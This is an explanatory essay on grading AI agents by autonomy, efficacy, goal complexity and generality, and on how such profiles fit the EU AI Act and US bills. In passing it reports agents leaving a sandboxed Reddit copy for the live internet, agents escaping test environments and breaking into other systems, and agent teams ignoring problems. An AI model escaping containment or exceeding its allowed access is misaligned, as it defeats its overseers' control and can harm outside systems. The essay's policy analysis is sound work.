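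Developers of the more autonomous types of product also disclose less about safety. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each product, such as test results and known incidents. They found nothing public for 66% of these entries on business platforms, 60% on browser agents and 44% on chat applications. Perplexity's Comet browser is at L4 to L5, the highest autonomy in the Index, but they found no safety evaluation specific to it and no outside testing. All these findings come from public information and demos, not from experiments on how the agents behave.

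The AI Agent Index's entry test treats A.3 as equivalent to L2. Although Kevin Feng worked on both the Index and the five-level scale, the two definitions don't match well. At L2, the user shares the work and can take over at any time, which is close to A.2. An A.3 agent needs input only on critical decisions, which is more like L3, where the agent consults the user, or L4, where it asks for approval.

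The mismatch probably makes little difference to the Index, because most types of product reach L3 or higher in at least one mode. It could matter a lot in a rule with a fixed cut-off. Feng and colleagues put OpenAI's Operator, an early agent that could use a web browser, at L2, so it would pass a test set at L2 but fail one set at L3. The scales can't be converted exactly, because an L2 agent may do most of a project or very little of it, depending on how the user divides the work.

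### Measuring efficacy by empowerment

Better measurements could settle some of these disputes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that choosing and validating metrics for their scales remains a large task, but they suggest some candidates, including empowerment for efficacy. Empowerment is an agent's capacity to influence what it later senses.

Empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and its later observations, measured in bits. If a robot has four possible moves and each reliably leads to a different view, its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If every move leaves it facing the same wall, its empowerment is 0.

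Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put empowerment on a scale from 0 to 1. Observation-only systems are at about 0. Constrained impact covers scores below 0.33, intermediate impact runs from 0.33 to just under 0.67, and comprehensive impact starts at 0.67. They don't justify these cut-offs or explain how to turn bits into a score. The obvious method is to divide by a maximum, but the choice of maximum can then change the grade. The robot with 2 bits scores 0.5 (intermediate) if the maximum is 4 bits and 0.2 (constrained) if it is 10.

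Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, have since estimated a version of this quantity for agents that read and write text. They call it effective empowerment:

effective empowerment = the average of I(a; s* | s) over the situations s that the agent meets

Here, a is the agent's action, s* is the situation a random number of steps later, and I is the mutual information, or how much knowing the action helps to predict s*. This measure depends on what the agent actually does, and so on its skill, whereas the original measure assumes the best possible use of the available actions.

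Song and colleagues estimate it by training a system to score how likely each later observation is, first from the current observation alone and then from that observation plus the agent's action. The difference between the two scores shows how much the action mattered.

They checked the method on two kinds of simple puzzle, where they could also calculate empowerment directly. The estimates followed the direct values closely, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. In one puzzle, an agent that didn't reason step by step before acting had an empowerment of 0.01 bits, compared with 0.19 for one that did.

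Results on realistic tasks were more mixed. In three of four web-browsing settings, agents with more empowerment also performed better, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The fourth setting, a shopping site, showed no such relationship. The correlation across all four settings together was only 0.39.

Some high scores had little to do with competence. In a customer-service test, smaller models invented invalid tool calls, which produced a variety of error messages and so raised their empowerment scores. In another test, a model left the researchers' copy of Reddit for real websites in 40% of its runs. Song and colleagues regard its score as inflated because the agent was failing at its task, but a high score would be a useful warning to a regulator that the agent had reached the live internet.

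These results can't be compared with the proposed cut-offs. They are in bits, each applies to a particular environment, and some are negative, such as −0.112 bits for typing an invalid password. True mutual information is never negative, so the negative values come from the approximation. For the puzzles, Song and colleagues also calculated the theoretical maximum, which would allow a score between 0 and 1. That requires knowing how every action changes the environment, which isn't realistic for the open web.

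More basically, empowerment measures how many outcomes an agent can bring about, not how much they matter. A switch that cuts the power to a hospital gives its owner 1 bit, the same as the switch on a desk lamp. Song and colleagues also note that empowerment doesn't capture indirect influence over the beliefs and decisions of others. In a mediated environment, an agent's influence is mainly of this kind. Empowerment would therefore reveal little about a chatbot that gives people bad medical advice.

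### Measuring goal complexity by task length

For goal complexity, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest looking at how long people need for the tasks a system can complete. The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long a human expert takes on each task and fits a curve that uses this time to predict a model's chance of success. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. A horizon of eight hours means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert eight hours, however quickly the model itself works.

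These tests are becoming too easy for the newest models. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that even its revised set had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had concluded in METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

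The November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On the goal complexity scale, GC.4 involves balancing subgoals against one another, which often takes judgement, so a long time horizon in software doesn't show that a model can balance subgoals in other kinds of work.

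Even a perfect measurement of task length wouldn't give a goal complexity level, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel set no cut-offs for it. Ranking systems by task length would also conflict with their ratings. A professional game of Go can last several hours, while most taxi rides take less than one. Judged by how long the task takes a person, AlphaGo pursues a more complex goal than Waymo, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AlphaGo GC.2 and Waymo GC.4.

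Two of their more theoretical suggestions have similar problems. One is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description of a goal and the conditions for achieving it. But mathematicians can state a conjecture in one line and spend decades trying to prove it.

The other draws on the theory of computation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel associate GC.1 with P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and GC.3 and GC.4 with NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Go doesn't fit this pattern, because playing it is only a GC.2 goal, yet the game under Japanese rules, generalized to boards of any size, is provably outside P and almost certainly outside NP.

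Lassiter and Bent collect many more practical measures in a public compendium organised around Bent's five dimensions. One navigation measure scores an agent that reaches its destination by dividing the shortest possible distance by the distance it travelled. An agent that travels 20 metres to cover a 10-metre route scores 0.5, and one that fails to arrive scores 0. Another measure, the Tool Dexterity Index, adds 1 point for the best use of a tool, subtracts 1 for misuse and half a point for overlooking a better tool, then divides the total by the number of opportunities.

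These formulas make test results easier to compare, but they don't define where Bent's threshold level ends and the intermediate level begins. They also measure competence instead of stakes, so an agent that chose the right tool for deleting a customer's records would get full marks.

### Agreement between raters

Without accepted measurements, the levels depend on the judgement of whoever assigns them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, Feng and colleagues, Bent, and Staufer and colleagues don't report any test of whether independent raters give the same systems the same levels. The experiments on how people attribute causality to AI don't test this either, because the researchers set the level of autonomy in each scenario themselves.

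At least one other annotator reviewed each entry in the Index, and Staufer and colleagues report discrepancies in only 37 of 1,350 fields, or under 3%. This low rate does not show that annotators agreed about autonomy, because only 30 of the fields contain autonomy levels, while many others record facts such as the developer's name or the release date. The annotators could have disagreed about the autonomy of all 30 products without exceeding the reported total. Wide ranges such as L1 to L4 also make agreement easier.

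A proper test would give several raters the same information about each system and have them assign levels independently. For a rule with a cut-off at A.3, the raters would only need to agree on which side of the cut-off each system falls. That could still be difficult, because three of the four profiled systems are next to the cut-off, with ChatGPT-3.5 at A.2 and both AlphaGo and Claude at A.3.

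## From profile to rule: what the scales imply for regulation

A cut-off such as A.3 matters only if crossing it triggers some duty. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel attach a different regulatory question to each scale. The Nature version adds more specific safeguards, according to 凤凰网科技.

| Dimension | What it decides | Low levels | High levels | Reported additions in the Nature version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
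| Autonomy | How strongly people supervise the agent | Periodic review | Continuous monitoring, with a way to override the agent | Full action logs, hard-coded stop conditions, emergency shutdown |
| Efficacy | Which safety requirements apply | Basic controls | Comprehensive safety measures and impact assessments | Stronger chains of accountability, records that auditors can check |
| Goal complexity | How to check that the agent does what its principal wants | Comparing its output with its instructions | Scalable oversight and interpretability | An ID for each action, continuous audits, standard protocols for communication between agents |
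| Generality | Whether sector rules are enough | Rules for one sector | Rules that span sectors | Central coordination between sectors |

Scalable oversight is a group of methods for evaluating work that people can't easily judge directly, for example by arranging evaluators in layers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing by studying its internal processes.

The shutdown proposals are mainly a response to speed. 凤凰网科技 gives the example of an agent that controls a power grid and misreads a voltage fluctuation. It could reroute power wrongly several times before its supervisor understood the first alarm. Besides naming a human supervisor, someone therefore has to check that this person has the time, information and authority to take over.

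Some safeguards depend on two scales, although giving each scale its own safeguard makes the scheme easy to follow. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that the strength of oversight should "directly correspond" to an agent's independence. Taken literally, this means AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet need equally strong supervision, because both are at A.3. A sensible rule would combine autonomy with efficacy, for example by requiring continuous monitoring only for agents that reach both A.4 and E.3.

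Goal complexity is also an imperfect guide to how hard an agent is to check. An agent that proves theorems probably belongs at GC.4, yet proof software can check its result line by line. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's example of easy validation is a program that summarises documents. They would test it against summaries written by people, but someone would have to read a 5,000-page case file to check a summary of it.

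### Duties for a car and for a computer-using agent

Waymo (A.4, E.4, GC.4, G.2) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools (A.3, E.3, GC.4, G.3) make a good test, because neither ranks above the other overall. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't write out duties for them in 2025, but their principles suggest something like this:

| Dimension | Waymo | Computer-using agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Continuous monitoring, and a car that can stop safely by itself | A person's approval for critical decisions, such as large payments and deletions, and a log of everything else |
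| Efficacy | Road tests and an impact assessment before the service opens | Limits on accounts, files and spending, set separately for each deployment |
| Goal complexity | Crash and traffic-violation records, plus tests of how the car trades speed against safety | Audits of whole sequences of actions, because the final output may hide how the agent produced it |
| Generality | A transport regulator | Common rules for all uses, plus the rules of each sector |

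The levels leave out important details. Cutting a car's power on a motorway would be dangerous, so an emergency shutdown for Waymo has to mean pulling over. A remote operator would often react too late to prevent a collision. For the computer-using agent, the main task is to settle which decisions count as critical, which the definition of A.3 leaves open.

Both systems are at GC.4, but their regulators would have very different evidence. A transport regulator can count crashes over millions of miles. No equivalent count exists for an agent that negotiates with suppliers one day and writes a market analysis the next.

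### What decides the outcome under the EU AI Act

The first definition in Article 3 of the EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, describes an AI system as a machine-based system designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". Under Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, this means some independence from human involvement. The definition doesn't grade that independence, so A.1 and A.4 systems satisfy it equally.

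The Act's high-risk tier depends mainly on use. *Article 6* covers AI systems that are products, or safety components of products, and need third-party approval under listed EU product laws. It also covers listed uses in eight areas, including recruitment, credit scoring and border control. For these uses, intended purpose is "the only relevant determinant", according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding. Adding a human supervisor doesn't take a system out of the tier.

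A list of high-risk uses can produce the opposite result from a profile. A program that ranks job applications for a manager to read might rate only A.1 for autonomy and E.2 for efficacy, but it is high-risk because its use is listed. An agent that trades its owner's shares all day without asking could rate A.4 and lose a lot of money, but share trading isn't a listed use. Financial law would still apply to it. A law that replaced the list with cut-offs for autonomy and efficacy could reverse both results.

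Generality affects a system's risk classification indirectly. The European Commission would treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough to exclude those uses if the marketing promotes them. The computer-using agent could therefore be high-risk because of how its developer describes it, while its G.3 rating depends on what it can do. A driverless car would be covered through product law, although the Act leaves most of the detailed requirements for motor vehicles to vehicle legislation.

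Within the high-risk tier, a profile would mostly inform decisions. Article 14 requires human oversight in proportion to a system's risks, autonomy and context of use, and the A.0 to A.5 scale could give providers and inspectors a common vocabulary for this. Low goal complexity would also support a provider's claim that a system is exempt because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The exemption would still legally depend on the task, however, and systems that profile individual people can't use it.

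Separate rules apply to the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classifies as carrying systemic risk. Under *Article 51*, the Act presumes that a model has the "high impact capabilities" that put it in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of computer arithmetic). The presumption concerns only the model, so it doesn't change when an agent built on that model is given a browser and a bank login.

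The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. The criteria, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, start with the number of parameters, the training data and the computation. They also include the model's autonomy, the number of tasks it can do and the tools it can use, which overlap with three of the four scales. A profile could therefore affect a designation under the existing law. For example, evidence that a fairly small model can run highly autonomous agents could help persuade the Commission to designate it.

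The high-risk rules don't apply yet. After amendments in July 2026, the rules for listed uses start on 2 December 2027 and those for products on 2 August 2028.

### A single line in the American bills

The main bills before the US Congress also concentrate on models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, describes the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced AI evaluated and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model. In this account, the bills separate advanced models from other models but don't grade agents.

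One provision of the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. To use the power, CAISI would have to define those levels, and the autonomy scale is an obvious place to start. CAISI would need to adapt the scale, because a laboratory's research may involve thousands of agents and only a few people.

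### Bans and grades

A graded scheme can include a ban by setting a level that no agent may reach. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider A.5 undesirable except under strict conditions. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, allow no exception. The four researchers, all at the AI company Hugging Face, reviewed product descriptions, industry surveys and earlier research to see how autonomy affects 14 values, such as privacy, safety and truthfulness. They conclude that risks to people grow as users give up control, and they recommend semi-autonomous systems instead.

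They illustrate the danger with a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews prepared for war until people compared different warning systems and found the error. The case is a good argument for keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons, but it supports banning full autonomy in high-efficacy systems more than banning it everywhere.

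Mitchell and colleagues describe five levels of agent. At the lower four, the developer controls what code the agent can run and can therefore block it from contacting outsiders, for example. An agent at the top level creates and runs new code, so it can open security breaches that its developer never anticipated. If that is right, stricter versions of the same safeguards may not work for top-level agents, which is a reason to prohibit them.

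However, Mitchell and colleagues describe that level in two ways. Their table includes any system that creates and executes new code, which would cover an ordinary coding agent that asks permission before every step. Elsewhere they limit it to code "beyond predefined constraints". A ban based on the table would outlaw a lot of everyday software, including agents well below A.5. The two papers are much closer under the narrower wording.

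Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's exception is also very narrow, because one of its conditions is robust alignment, for which there is no generally accepted test. A regulator who took the conditions seriously would rarely grant the exception. The papers still differ on whether a harmless, fully contained agent may run without oversight, but this matters little for public safety.

### Changes, escapes and teams

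Any law based on profiles needs a rule for when to redo them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest only regular reappraisal, and they leave open when a changed agent counts as a new one. The EU AI Act has a trigger called "substantial modification", an unplanned change after release that affects a system's compliance with the high-risk rules or alters the purpose covered by its assessment. This would miss some changes that matter to a profile. For example, giving a calendar assistant access to its owner's bank account raises its efficacy, but the trigger wouldn't apply because paying household bills isn't a high-risk use.

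Reassessing an agent after every change isn't practical, since a user of Claude Code can switch on automatic approval in seconds. A better rule would set duties by the highest levels that an agent's tools and settings allow, much as Feng and colleagues' certificates would do for autonomy. The developer would then need a new assessment only when raising those levels, for example by adding payment tools or long-term memory. The rule would need a separate trigger for growth in the number of users.

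Efficacy ratings also assume that an agent stays inside its environment. In 2026, AI companies disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and broken into other systems. An agent rated E.1 in a sealed environment may reach E.3 or higher once it is on the internet, even with the same model and tools. Worse, the low rating would have justified weaker controls on the boundary that failed.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention in a footnote that highly capable agents might escape containment, but their matrix does not account for this. 凤凰网科技 reports that the Nature version includes sandbox escape among the risks to assess even in low-efficacy systems. Assessors could go further and rate each contained agent's efficacy twice, once with the containment intact and once without it. The second rating would determine how strong the containment has to be.

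Here a profile could fill a gap in the EU Act. The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but Article 3 defines that as testing "with a view to gathering reliable and robust data", which hardly describes an agent's accidental escape. The Act may therefore not apply when an agent's efficacy rises sharply. A duty based on the agent's possible efficacy rather than its release would also apply in the laboratory.

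Profiles of individual agents wouldn't predict how safely a team acts, because the same agent behaves differently in a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) found that teams can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, with agents in teams checking less and ignoring problems more often.

Profiles could make a team of agents look safer than it is. If ten agents have a coordinating agent as their principal, each might rate A.2 because the coordinator stays engaged and can take over, even though no person is supervising any of them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recognise that groups of agents may fail to coordinate or may collude, but they profile systems one at a time.

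The European Commission's draft guidelines offer a partial solution by treating linked agents as one system if their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose. Profiling the whole team as one system would show that nobody outside it is in control. But it wouldn't record how the team divides responsibility, even though Srinivasan and colleagues found that naming a safety lead made teams safer. It also wouldn't help much with agents that have different owners and interact only to trade.

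### Who assigns the levels and who is liable

According to 凤凰网科技, the Nature version leaves open who should draw up profiles and set the boundaries between levels. Under the EU Act, providers classify their own systems and national authorities supervise them. If A.3 carried costly duties, self-assessment would be risky because developers would have an incentive to claim A.2. The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies, while MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on independent verification organisations.

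An agent's developer knows most about its goal complexity and generality, which depend largely on the model. Autonomy and efficacy depend more on the business that deploys the agent, because it decides when the agent must ask permission and which accounts it can use. It would make sense for each to document its own part of the profile and for an outside assessor to check the result.

Liability could follow a similar division, but this too is unsettled. 凤凰网科技 reports that the Nature version calls for more legal and ethical research on how to divide responsibility among developers, deployers, integrators and platform owners. The SAFE AI Act takes a simpler approach and holds developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This gives victims an obvious company to sue, but it could also make a developer pay for a risk that its customer created, for instance by connecting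 an agent to the payroll and turning off approvals.

Under the EU AI Act, a business that makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose can already take on the provider's regulatory obligations. Similarly, a liability rule could use profiles to make the developer liable for harm at the levels it declared and the deployer liable for harm that resulted from raising them.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also point to the law of agency, which has long dealt with the limits of an agent's authority and with delegation to subagents. But unlike a human agent, who may have to pay for damage caused by exceeding their authority, an AI agent has no money of its own, so a person or company has to bear the loss. Declared levels might help a court choose between the developer and the deployer when one of them exceeded those levels, but not when an agent stayed within them and still caused harm.
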